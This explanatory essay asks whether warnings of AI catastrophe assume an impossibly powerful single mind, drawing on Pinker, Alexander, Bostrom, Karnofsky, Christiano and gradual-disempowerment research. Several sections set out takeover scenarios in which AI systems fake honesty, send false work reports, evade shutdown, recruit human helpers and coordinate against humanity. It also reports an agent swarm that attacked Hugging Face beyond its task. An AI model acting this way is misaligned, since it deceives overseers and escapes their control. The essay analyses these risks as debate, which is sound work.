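# Do warnings of AI catastrophe overestimate how powerful a single artificial mind can become?

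## What is the dispute about?

In autumn 2026 two writers argued in public letters over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) called most such scenarios "preposterous". In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied that each generation of AI has been more intelligent than the last, and that nobody has given a good reason why this growth would stop at or below the human level.

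Their dispute is part of an older disagreement about how powerful a single artificial mind can become. Critics say the warnings of AI catastrophe describe one godlike machine that could not exist. Some defenders answer that AI could improve itself fast enough to become nearly that powerful. Others say a catastrophe would not require such a powerful machine.

Pinker opened a second essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), with an example of what he objects to, taken from "AI 2027", an April 2025 forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In its "race" ending, a superintelligent AI behaves well until people trust it, covers prairies and icecaps with factories, and in mid-2030 kills almost everyone with biological weapons because humans are in its way. Alexander does not think such an outcome is more likely than not, and Pinker cites him as putting the chance that AI wipes out humanity at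 between one in five and one in three. Pinker also thinks AI poses dangers. He subtitled his first letter "The dangers of AI are real, but doomerism may be counterproductive."

The exchange came during a period of such warnings. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", as Lichtenberg reported in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, supported him and put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%.

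### Who counts as a "doomer"

"Doomer" is an informal and often hostile label for people who think that advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The related slang term "p(doom)" means the probability a person assigns to such an outcome. In *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, Singal calls the American researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky the godfather of the camp. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

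The word "doomer" suits Alexander less well, because it suggests certainty and he gives humanity a two-in-three chance or better. One of the posts that Pinker links for Alexander's odds explains why he is "not as much of a doomer". The word also tends to carry an accusation. *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, an essay in Persuasion, describes "doomers" as people who seriously misrepresent what advanced AI is and what risks it carries. Yet some of the people called doomers have adopted the name. Liron Shapira, who expects AI to cause extinction, hosts a programme called Doom Debates.

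Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* makes a different complaint, that doomers and boosters (people who promote AI) are less distinct than they look because both proclaim how awesome the technology is. Some readers go further and suspect that the warnings are disguised advertising. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* argues for a third possibility, that the people giving the warnings are sincere but wrong. The dispute over individual minds is only about whether the warnings are true, which doesn't depend on whether they are sincere.

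### What counts as one mind

Current AI systems can run as many copies at once, although the phrase "an AI" suggests one machine in one place. A developer first trains a model, using a program that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well and does well on practice tasks. Training a leading model takes many specialised chips and a lot of money. The trained model is physically a set of files, which the developer can copy onto as many servers as it can afford. Each running copy is called an instance, and thousands can run at once, each handling its own conversation. All instances share what the model learned in training, but what one instance learns during a task normally stays with that instance unless a message or a shared file carries it to the others.

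An agent is a model with tools and a task. Software around the model lets it run code, search the web or send messages, feeds the results back, and repeats the cycle until the task ends. Agents can also start other agents. Singal compares the resulting hierarchy to a human organisation, but much faster. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) describes agents that copy themselves, assign parts of a problem to the copies and then combine the results.

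"One mind" could mean a single instance of a model, all the instances of one model, or a coordinated group of agents that may not share the same weights. Instances of one model don't always act together. Suppose one instance drafts a lawsuit while another, on a different customer's account, drafts the defence. They have the same weights and much the same habits of thought, but they work for opposite ends, and it would be strange to count them as one actor. Many agents can also act as one. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents (a group that works on a shared task and exchanges messages) found ways to communicate that OpenAI had not anticipated and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. It may have made little difference to the people under attack whether they faced one intruder or many.

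An individual mind, in this sense, is one AI system that acts as a single agent with one set of aims, in contrast to a group of agents, a company or an economy. Whether there is one set of aims is probably the most useful test, although it leaves hard cases, such as a swarm that shares an aim for only a few hours. The test prevents an easy confusion, in which a critic means a single instance and a defender means every copy of a model working together.

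### Superintelligence and its three forms

Most warnings concern superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Such a system need not be all-knowing or all-powerful. But people use the term differently, which is partly why the debate is heated. Singal describes systems that can easily outthink humans on a wide variety of tasks. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* includes self-improvement in the definition and reports a warning from Meta's chief AI officer, Alexander Wang, about a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter" than humans in every field. Pinker accuses the doomers of imagining perfect omniscience. Most of them would deny it, but Shapira (2026), in *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity?*, explicitly defends the claim that "godlike" superintelligence is coming soon.

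In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms such a system could take. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises them.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A system that reasoned like a competent lawyer at 250 times the pace would get through a working year of reading in a day. The outside world would seem very slow to it, and a week-long laboratory experiment would seem to last nearly five years.

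A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that interact. It does best on work that divides into parts, and adding members or organising them better can improve it. A hundred thousand instances of an AI, none of them better than a good engineer, could each search a different part of the world's software for flaws and together do what no existing team could.

*Quality superintelligence*, an online encyclopaedia entry by Pablo and Leo, defines a quality superintelligence as a mind that is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. It could carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot. The usual analogy is that it would be to humans roughly what humans are to chimpanzees. A chimpanzee presumably could not prove a theorem in number theory, even with more time or with other chimpanzees to help.

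Critics who say that no single mind could become so powerful are mostly objecting to the quality form. The speed and collective forms require only thoughts that a capable human could also have had, given enough time or enough colleagues. On the definition above, a speed superintelligence with one set of aims is still an individual mind, but a collective one is an individual mind only if its members work toward the same aims.

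### Intelligence, capability and power

There is no agreed definition of intelligence. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* notes that in 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring, explaining the new intelligence tests, resorted to defining intelligence as what the tests test, and that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected about seventy definitions from experts, no two quite alike. The essay argues that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in quantities at all. If that is right, "1,000 times smarter" has no clear meaning. For this dispute, it is enough to define intelligence roughly as the ability to solve new problems across many fields by reasoning and learning.

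Capability is narrower than intelligence and easier to observe. It is what a system can get done on a given kind of task, with whatever tools it has. Power is the ability to bring about outcomes in the world, including outcomes that other people want to prevent. Intelligence, capability and power can change separately. For example, a model with fixed weights can gain capability and power while its intelligence stays the same. On its own, it can only produce text. With a web browser and a place to run code, it can complete many tasks that it could not before, so its capability has risen. If it also has a bank account and employees who follow its instructions, it has gained power as well.

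Industry definitions often blur these distinctions. OpenAI's charter describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is a statement about capability. According to press reports cited in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft treated AGI as achieved only once OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, which is much closer to a measure of power. The essay objects that economic value is a relation between a thing and the people who want it, so it can change while the thing stays the same. Power is relational in the same way. An AI system that can break into most networks this year may be able to break into few of them next year, even if its skill is unchanged, because defenders have used similar systems to fix the flaws.

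Keeping the terms apart also makes sense of positions that otherwise look inconsistent. In an interview that Mounk published as *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, the AI entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan does not belittle what the systems can do, and he has argued at times that something like AGI may already be here. But he considers extinction by AI about as likely as aliens landing tomorrow.

### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

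The idea that an artificial mind could far surpass humanity in a short time goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good's paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965). Good claims in the first sentence that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he did not write the paper as a warning.

In a passage reproduced on the reading site Bookmate, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine would do it better than people can and could produce a machine better than itself. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and that human intelligence would fall far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would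 be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, spells out a step that Good left implicit, which is that the process repeats. One AI system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better than the last at building its successor. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. Ord applies the term whether humans still do almost all the work or the process is fully automated, and whether the gains soon taper off or keep accelerating. An intelligence explosion is the special case in which the loop is strong enough to make the growth rate of AI capability rise steeply.

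Good's premises do not show that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, because they leave open how much better each machine would be than the last and how long each improvement would take. If the improvements shrink or remain slow, machines could keep designing better machines for a long time without an explosion. Good also compared his machine with the cleverest individual, but large teams build AI systems, and a machine might outdo every member of a team without outdoing the team as a whole.

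Ord points out that several recent mathematical models of the loop track the efficiency of AI rather than its intelligence. They measure how much research labour a company gets from a fixed amount of compute, the computing power available for training and running AI systems. Ord suggests that "labour explosion" would be a more precise name for what they describe. The company would have vastly more artificial researchers of about the same ability, which looks more like Bostrom's collective form than like a single mind becoming far more intelligent.

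### Four claims inside one objection

The objection that doomers overestimate individual minds combines four claims, and each of them could be true while the other three are false.

One claim is that intelligence has a low ceiling, meaning a level of capability beyond which a system cannot improve, whatever sets the limit. At a live debate that Shapira recorded in June 2026, a challenger named Igor suggested that intelligence may be less like strength and more like the smoothness of a polished ball, and that humans are already nearly smooth, with only a few grades of polish left to gain. He added that a godlike system might need more power than there is on Earth. Hardly anyone denies that some ceiling exists, and Alexander too expects progress to level off eventually, so the claim matters only if the ceiling is low. Even a low ceiling on the quality of thought would leave room for AI systems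 to think faster and run in greater numbers.

Leverage is how much real-world power a given gain in intelligence brings, and the claim of weak leverage is that it brings little. A system might be more intelligent than every human and still achieve little because it has to wait for experiments, lacks materials, or depends on people who refuse to cooperate. The commentator Richard Hanania argued along these lines from diminishing returns to intelligence, in an article that led to the email exchange he published as *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*. If leverage is weak enough, the height of the ceiling on intelligence hardly matters. Pinker argues that any mind depends on knowledge that only observation and experiment can supply. His argument belongs partly to this claim and partly to the previous one, since missing knowledge limits both what a system can work out and what it can do.

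A critic could also accept a high ceiling and strong leverage and dispute only the pace. On this view, AI helps to build better AI, but progress does not compound quickly because later improvements are harder to find or each round takes about as long as the one before. Superhuman systems would still arrive, but perhaps over decades, which would give people longer to prepare for them and to learn from the failures of weaker systems.

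The remaining claim is that power would be spread over many systems, which would belong to rival companies and states and limit one another's power. This claim places no limit on how capable each system is, so it could be true of a world full of superhuman machines, as long as none of them dominated. Whether people would be safe in such a world is a separate question.

Evans and colleagues show that someone can accept one of these claims without the other. They think the picture of "a single, titanic mind" that lifts itself to godlike intelligence is almost certainly wrong, so they accept that power will be spread out. But they also expect an intelligence explosion among billions of people and even more AI agents. They therefore agree with Pinker on the first point but not on the second.

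## Do the warnings assume one godlike mind, and do they need to?

The godlike machine that critics describe combines separate assumptions about how many AI systems there will be, how powerful they will become and how fast the change will happen. Several of the best-known warnings make at least one of these assumptions. But some arguments for expecting a catastrophe make none of them, and those arguments are harder for the critics to answer.

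### The critics' charge

In Understanding AI's *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee objects that stories of AI doom are too simple. He says it is silly to dismiss the warnings as science fiction, because talking computers and self-driving cars were science fiction a generation ago. But he thinks the stories simplify events as the film *The Imitation Game* does. The film shows Alan Turing breaking German codes with about six mathematicians, when thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park. Stories of AI doom similarly have a moment that changes everything, when an AI begins to redesign itself, and a lone character whose abilities nobody can match.

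Lee doubts that such a moment will come, because AI already helps to build AI. He counted more than 30 places in Meta's paper on its Llama 3.1 models where the company had used Llama-based models to filter or generate training data. Meta still needed more people than before, and the paper lists 736 of them, against about 170 for Llama 2. Lee also doubts that AI will act as a single character. OpenAI gives each ChatGPT customer a separate instance, and he expects companies to keep doing this, since the world has far more computing power than one copy of a model can use efficiently. He notes that an unaided person loses to the best chess software, but a person with powerful chess software of her own has a much more even match.

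Jerry Kaplan attacks different assumptions in a Persuasion essay arguing against Andrea Miotti, who had called in the same magazine for an international treaty to ban superintelligence. According to Kaplan, the doomers assume that intelligence can be measured and compared between people and machines, that machines will soon improve themselves without limit, and that they will develop goals of their own, even exterminating humanity. He doesn't mention the number of machines, so his objections would apply equally to a world with many AI systems. *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, extends the complaint to policy, and its subtitle calls AGI "the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance".

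People who worry about AI agree that the picture is common. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano contrasts what he expects with the stereotype of a powerful, malicious system. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues write in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that risk scenarios usually portray a fairly sudden loss of control. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) lists works by Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the team behind "AI 2027" among the conventional accounts in which AI systems rapidly seize control. The picture also comes from people who sell AI. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that "the takeoff has started" and that with enough intelligence and energy "we can theoretically have anything else".

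### What the best-known warnings assume

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* comes closest to the critics' description. Lee quotes its account of a "seed AI" that reaches "radical superintelligence" through recursive self-improvement, possibly within "minutes, hours, or days". Bostrom also expected the first such system to become a "singleton", a single entity in control of the world. But in the passage Lee quotes, Bostrom writes only that "under some conditions" the process "might" continue long enough to reach that level. His definition of a singleton would also cover a world government, and he devotes a chapter to worlds in which many AI systems compete.

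The powers Bostrom had in mind fall short of omnipotence. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, lists them in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes. They include hacking into software across the world, manipulating people, making money quickly, planning better than any human and developing weapons that could overpower armies.

Yudkowsky and Soares assert near-certainty in their title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They illustrate the argument with a story about an AI called Sable, which works through many copies and acquires money and human helpers. The copies share one set of aims, so Sable counts as one mind. Whether a real system would have such unified aims is disputed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called it a "hidden assumption" of the doomers that an AI would pursue a single, narrow goal. A reply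 in the online discussion *On the Adolescence of Technology* objects that this is "a carefully argued conclusion". Either way, the argument depends on this claim about what an AI would want, and measuring how intelligent AI can become would not settle it.

"AI 2027" has many more actors than the critics' picture. Its leading company runs hundreds of thousands of copies of one model, which speed up AI research over a period of months, while a Chinese project tries to catch up. In the "race" ending, the American and Chinese systems strike a bargain at humanity's expense, which combines power that had been divided. A large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio prepared the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for governments, and it makes much weaker claims. It describes loss of control as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to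 regain it, and it reports wide disagreement about how likely that is.

Amodei's own warning in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) concerns a group of agents. He describes the OpenAI swarm that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 as a "fanatically devoted collective". He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He expects the possible damage to keep growing after that if AI becomes more powerful without the necessary safeguards. In an earlier 2026 essay, he wrote of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Quartz explains as millions of AI systems "coordinating flawlessly". Flawless coordination is a strong assumption, since a million systems that never disagree would behave much like one.

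| Warning | One agent or many? | How powerful? | How sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* (2014) | Mainly one, with a chapter on many | Far above humans in planning, hacking, persuasion and technology | Possibly minutes to days |
| Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) | Many copies with one set of aims | Far enough above humans to make defeat nearly certain | No fixed speed, but a threshold after which mistakes are fatal |
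| "AI 2027" (2025) | Many copies, in two rival projects | Vastly superhuman by the end | Months |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | One or more | Enough to escape control | No fixed speed |
| Amodei (September 2026) | A swarm | Enough to hijack the internet, and rising | Accelerating, with serious danger in 6 to 12 months |

The critics are therefore right about some warnings and wrong about others. They are most accurate about how capable the warnings assume AI will be, because Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares, and "AI 2027" all rely on systems far beyond any human. They are least accurate about the number of systems. Lee is right that every customer gets a separate instance, but this answers these scenarios only if the instances also have different aims.

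### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Karnofsky thinks a catastrophe wouldn't require the powers on Bostrom's list. In his argument, AI systems are about as capable as skilled humans, and the danger comes from how many of them there could be.

He assumes that around 2036 a company trains an AI system that can do more or less any intellectual task a person could do remotely from a computer. His inputs come from a report by Ajeya Cotra, known as "biological anchors", on how much computing such a system would need. Training takes about 10^30 floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary arithmetic steps that computers perform. Running one copy takes about 10^14 of them per second. The calculation that went into training could therefore run a copy for

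10^30 FLOP ÷ 10^14 FLOP per second = 10^16 seconds,

which is about 300 million years. Divided among many copies, that would be enough for roughly 300 million of them to work for a year each.

Karnofsky estimates that this would be more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. He regards it as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and could also research how to run more copies on the same chips.

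The result depends entirely on the ratio of the computing used for training to the computing needed to run one copy, and both numbers are uncertain. If training took a thousand times less computing and running a copy took the same amount, there would be about 300,000 copies, roughly the workforce of a very large company. If instead training stayed the same and each copy needed ten times as much computing, there would be about 30 million. Karnofsky assumed that running a copy takes a tenth of the computing in the report's central estimate, which raises the count, but he also assumed a comparatively small training run, which lowers it. He says the report's central assumptions would give a higher figure than his.

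The argument that a large number of AI workers would be a threat needs further premises. Karnofsky stipulates that the systems coordinate to overthrow humanity, and leaves the reasons for other essays. The systems must also survive attempts to shut them down. He suggests that they could recruit human allies to rent servers and buy property on their behalf, or send a company false reports of useful work while using its machines for their own purposes. From a secure base, they could make money, develop weapons and break into other people's computers. He concedes that if their intentions became obvious too early, humans could attack the few places that house most of the servers.

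Lee's point about chess software is probably the best objection. If every government and company has its own AI systems, the defenders would also have hundreds of millions of skilled workers, and rebel AIs would have no advantage in numbers. Karnofsky calls this a reasonable objection to many horror stories about AI. He replies that a balance of power among humans doesn't help if the AI systems on all sides have goals that differ from ours and are willing to work together. In that case, the relevant comparison is between the number of AIs and the number of humans, regardless of which company owns which AI.

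The reply is valid, but it depends heavily on the stipulated premise. The calculation gives no reason to expect that systems from different developers would side with one another against their users. Lee doubts that they would even have lasting goals. ChatGPT's personality resets with every conversation, and he expects people to leave short-term tactical decisions to AI while keeping the strategic ones. A commenter on his essay answered that companies and armies that take humans out of the loop will outcompete those that keep them in. The July 2026 attack also counts against Lee's confidence because, by Amodei's account, the agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Still, those agents belonged to one company and shared one task, while Karnofsky's strongest scenario requires worldwide cooperation.

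His second scenario is set in a world that deliberately runs very few human-level AI systems. A single AI could break into enough servers to copy itself a few times, find some human allies and earn the money to rent more servers. It would have little competition because so few other systems would be running. This scenario begins with one mind, but one no cleverer than a good hacker, and it depends on poor computer security rather than worldwide cooperation.

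### Christiano's two scenarios

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano describes two ways people could lose control while many different AI systems do ordinary jobs. He calls one "going out with a whimper" and the other "going out with a bang".

The whimper starts from the fact that learning by trial and error works best on goals that can be measured quickly. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, but there is no such test for helping Bob decide whether he ought to vote for her. Christiano gives other pairs, such as reducing reported crime and preventing crime. Machine learning makes the measurable goal in each pair much easier to pursue and helps less with the other. As companies and governments hand more decisions to AI systems, those systems would get better and better at raising profits and reported safety. Eventually the easiest way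 to do this would be to manipulate customers and suppress complaints. Human judgement would lose its influence over where society goes, and there may be no point at which everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

One objection is that people notice bad measures and replace them, as they have long done with sales targets and crime statistics. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano accepts that this will work for a while, but argues that the repairs will eventually become too complicated for human reasoning. People will then have to automate the repairs too, which means choosing another measurable target. The outcome depends largely on whether developers find general solutions or only patches that stop working as systems grow. Christiano offers no measurements on this, and his examples illustrate what could happen.

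The bang concerns AI systems that seek influence. Training tries out a vast number of behaviours and keeps those that score well. A system that understood its situation and wanted influence would score well, because doing its job is a good way to gain more responsibility. Developers could not easily remove such systems by rewarding the ones that seem honest, since an influence-seeker would learn to seem honest. At first these systems would be useful and harmless. Then, during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, some of them would begin to fail, their failures would worsen the crisis, and more systems would have reason to stop cooperating.

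This scenario avoids the weakest premise in Karnofsky's argument because the systems don't have to agree on a plan or share a final goal. Each only has to respond to the same change, that humans can no longer recover from a widespread failure of automation. Bank runs similarly happen without any conspiracy among the depositors.

Christiano himself raises a good counterargument, which is that developers change successful systems gradually, so a system might already be doing roughly the right thing before it became sophisticated enough to fake good behaviour. He answers that later systems will be sophisticated enough, and that if their goals are still slightly wrong, training could push them toward seeking influence as easily as toward the intended goal. He says he doesn't know how often this would happen, but finds it very plausible that it would happen by default.

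Neither scenario requires an AI that is much more intelligent than people, though both need AI systems that together out-think the humans supervising them. On AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano imagined delegating the world's work to 100 billion AI "employees". He said humans could not reverse that decision later, because by then almost everyone doing anything in the world would be an AI that did not want them to. He also accepts that if progress were fast enough, there would be no time for wide deployment, and the same problems would arise inside one AI laboratory. He would then expect something closer to the caricature.

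### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues go further, arguing that people could lose control of their civilisation even if AI systems had no hostile intentions, made no coordinated attempt to seize power and did not suddenly become more capable.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies, states and cultures currently serve human interests fairly well. One reason is that people steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. The other is that the systems have to serve people because they cannot run without human work, which Kulveit and colleagues think is easy to overlook because it has always been true. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. A state that lives on taxes from its citizens' work has reason to keep them healthy, educated and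 reasonably content, and it would lose that reason if it came to live on taxes from AI companies instead.

The next premise is that AI can replace people in nearly all of these roles. Earlier machines automated narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other jobs. An AI that matched people across almost all intellectual work would leave them few jobs to move to. Firms that kept humans in charge would lose business to firms that did not, and young people would have less reason to spend years learning skills that AI was about to take over.

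The losses would then reinforce one another. Companies that had grown rich by replacing workers could use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which would help them replace more workers. In the milder outcome, people might stay comfortable, living on investments or a basic income, but lose their say over what the economy produces. In the worse outcome, AI companies would outbid them for land and energy until people struggled to afford necessities, even as the economy grew. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction.

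*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI dangers, lists gradual loss of control as a risk that involves many agents and that no single agent or event causes. Lee's complaint about lone characters therefore doesn't apply to this argument, which could still hold if intelligence has a low limit. The argument does depend on AI being able to compete with people in most jobs, which some critics also doubt.

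Jedlička objects that people in this scenario hardly ever fight back, and that every feedback loop in it makes the problem worse. Historically, new technologies have provoked strikes, political movements, regulation and sometimes war, and he finds it implausible that a society would slide toward catastrophe without serious opposition. He also points out that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. A widespread belief that an AI takeover was near could cause upheaval before AI had the ability to take over. His criticism may therefore not be reassuring, because the conflict he expects could end badly.

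*Gradual Disempowerment* partly answers this. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to resist but think competition will displace those who do. A country that protected human jobs might fall behind one that did not, and its voters would form their opinions in a culture that AI increasingly shaped.

The industry's behavior in autumn 2026 gives some evidence for each side. When Amodei called for slower progress, he was doing what Jedlička says the gradual scenarios leave out. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. That is the competitive pressure Kulveit and colleagues describe. They sometimes write as though the slide were the default, so it matters that Jedlička has shown it is not inevitable, though he has not shown that resistance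 would be strong enough to stop it.

Researchers have not settled on one of these scenarios. In 2021 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett published *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, which asked people working on AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to judge how it had happened. The options included a Bostrom-style superintelligence, both of Christiano's scenarios, war and misuse. The respondents disagreed widely, and no scenario dominated. The survey is five years old and did not measure how likely a catastrophe is. But it shows that specialists in 2021 already took other scenarios seriously besides a single superintelligence.

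### What depends on the godlike premise

If the critics are right that no AI system will ever be so far ahead of humanity that resistance is hopeless, near-certainty about catastrophe is no longer justified. Someone who believes in an overwhelming gap can be confident that the AI would win without knowing how, much as one can predict that a grandmaster will beat a beginner. Without that gap, the outcome depends on the details. The rebel AIs in Karnofsky's scenario need shared aims, secure servers and luck, and each requirement lowers their probability of success. Christiano himself writes that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be highly unlikely. Arguments of this kind can support the claim that the risk is serious, perhaps large, but not the claim in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

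The claim that humanity gets only one chance would also weaken. Yudkowsky and Soares reason that nobody can learn from a failed attempt to control a superintelligence, because nobody would survive it. If capability grows in steps and many organisations have it, weaker systems should fail first and less badly. Amodei treats the Hugging Face attack as such a lesson and calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI can go wrong. Part of the claim would still hold, though. Christiano warns that a society which dealt well with small failures might never see a medium-sized one before the final breakdown. Karnofsky compares the problem to a revolution, where there are warning signs but people start fighting quickly once they see an opportunity to win. And if people lose their economic and political influence, even slowly, they may have no way to win it back.

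Other dangers would remain. A swarm that was good at hacking and mediocre at everything else could still do enormous damage. *Defining dangerous AI* (2025) similarly argues that the usual concept of AGI may be a poor guide to which systems are dangerous. Even Kaplan accepts that people could use AI to design deadly viruses, although he adds that the same systems could help develop vaccines.

The case for a total ban on superintelligence would lose its simplest argument. If any such system, built by anyone, would kill everyone, then almost any sacrifice to prevent it is justified, and a single country's refusal to take part would defeat the ban. If the danger comes in degrees, governments can weigh it against the benefits, and less drastic measures become reasonable. Amodei proposes several, including mandatory risk assessments, independent evaluators inside AI companies and speed limits that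 would prevent full recursive self-improvement. He runs a company that sells AI, so he has an interest in measures that let development continue, but his proposals don't depend on a godlike machine. One could still favour a ban out of caution, because nobody knows how large the gap will be.

A ban on superintelligence would not be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment, because the argument depends only on AI systems that match people at most work, and those would remain legal. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, and that making each system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough. They recommend trying to measure how much influence people are losing and protecting what remains.

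## Is there a limit to how intelligent one mind can be?

The dispute is over whether the limit on intelligence lies close to the best human minds or far above them. Some critics say intelligence is not a single quantity that could keep rising. Others say humans can already understand anything that can be understood, or that most tasks leave little room to do better than people.

### Is intelligence one quantity?

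In an open letter that Alexander quotes, Pinker accuses the doomers of treating intelligence as "a quantity of power" that they can extrapolate from animals through dull and clever humans to AI. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly. The technology writer Kevin Kelly made a similar argument in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). He argued that squirrels beat people at one kind of thinking because they can remember where they buried thousands of acorns. Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because minds differ along many dimensions.

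Hanania suggested to Pinker that psychologists have had to defend IQ tests against bad objections for so long that the argument may have primed people to place every species, and machines too, on a single scale of intelligence.

Alexander replies that he needs only an ordinary comparison. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the common meaning of the word, he expects GPT-9 to be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the series will pass humans. He also cites a 2017 parody by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, which claims to prove that no machine could ever be larger than a person. Size is not one quantity either. A snake can be many feet long but only inches tall, and a bubble can have a large surface with almost nothing inside it. Yet a cruise ship is plainly bigger than a human. Alexander argues that a word can be ambiguous in close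 cases and still be clear in extreme ones.

The parody works because a cruise ship is longer, wider, taller and heavier than a person, so it is bigger however one weighs those dimensions. An AI that beat every human at every intellectual task would be more intelligent in the same uncontroversial way. Current systems, as Alexander accepts, are "spiky", far better than people at some things and worse at others, so whether they are more intelligent overall depends on how one weighs the skills. He expects this unevenness to matter less over time, since a system that keeps improving should eventually pass humans even at its weakest skills. That is plausible, but it assumes that the weakest skills will keep improving, which some critics deny.

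Even if intelligence has many dimensions, as Kelly claims, a mind could far surpass humans on most of them. Kelly needs a further argument that the limit is near the human level, but he mostly asks what evidence there is that humans haven't already reached the maximum, if there is one.

### What a common factor shows

Pinker's account of separate mental mechanisms has to accommodate the well-established finding that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is likely to be better than average at completing number series. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a single number per person, called the general factor, or *g*, which typically accounts for about 40–50% of the differences between people's scores. Alexander cites research that found a similar factor in rats, primates and birds, and he suggests that across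 species it may depend on little more than how many neurons an animal has.

He thinks AI follows the same pattern. The models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in those skills. He cites a finding by Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto that one factor explains about 80% of the variance in an AI's scores "on any benchmark".

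Their paper, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), supports the figure but not quite that wording. The researchers gathered the scores of about 100 public language models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures as much of the variation among the models as possible. The first combination captured nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together captured about 97%. These percentages are for all the tests combined, so the first combination may explain much more than 80% of the variation on one test and much less on another.

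This is good evidence against a strong version of Pinker's view. If every skill depended on its own mechanism, we would learn little about a model's arithmetic from seeing its grammar improve. But the methods developers use to improve models have raised many abilities together. Pinker accepts that he underestimated how capable language models would become, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in September 2026.

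A common factor in test scores doesn't require a common mechanism, though. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that many small, independent abilities can produce such a factor. If each test draws on a large sample of these abilities, the samples overlap and the scores correlate, even though nothing in the mind corresponds to "general intelligence".

The analysis by Ruan and colleagues also gives no information about a ceiling, because it only describes how the models they studied differ from one another. Those models ranged from small to very large, and a model trained with more compute tends to be better at everything. Similarly, height, vocabulary and running speed all rise together in children between the ages of 4 and 14. A single factor, roughly their age, would explain most of the variation, but it couldn't be used to predict when they will stop growing.

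The human and machine factors also come from separate calculations. A model's position among other models does not place it on the human scale, because its pattern of strengths can be quite unlike any person's. The tests cover what researchers have found easy to score, but an AI trying to take over a company might need a skill that no benchmark measures, such as recognizing when an employee is bluffing.

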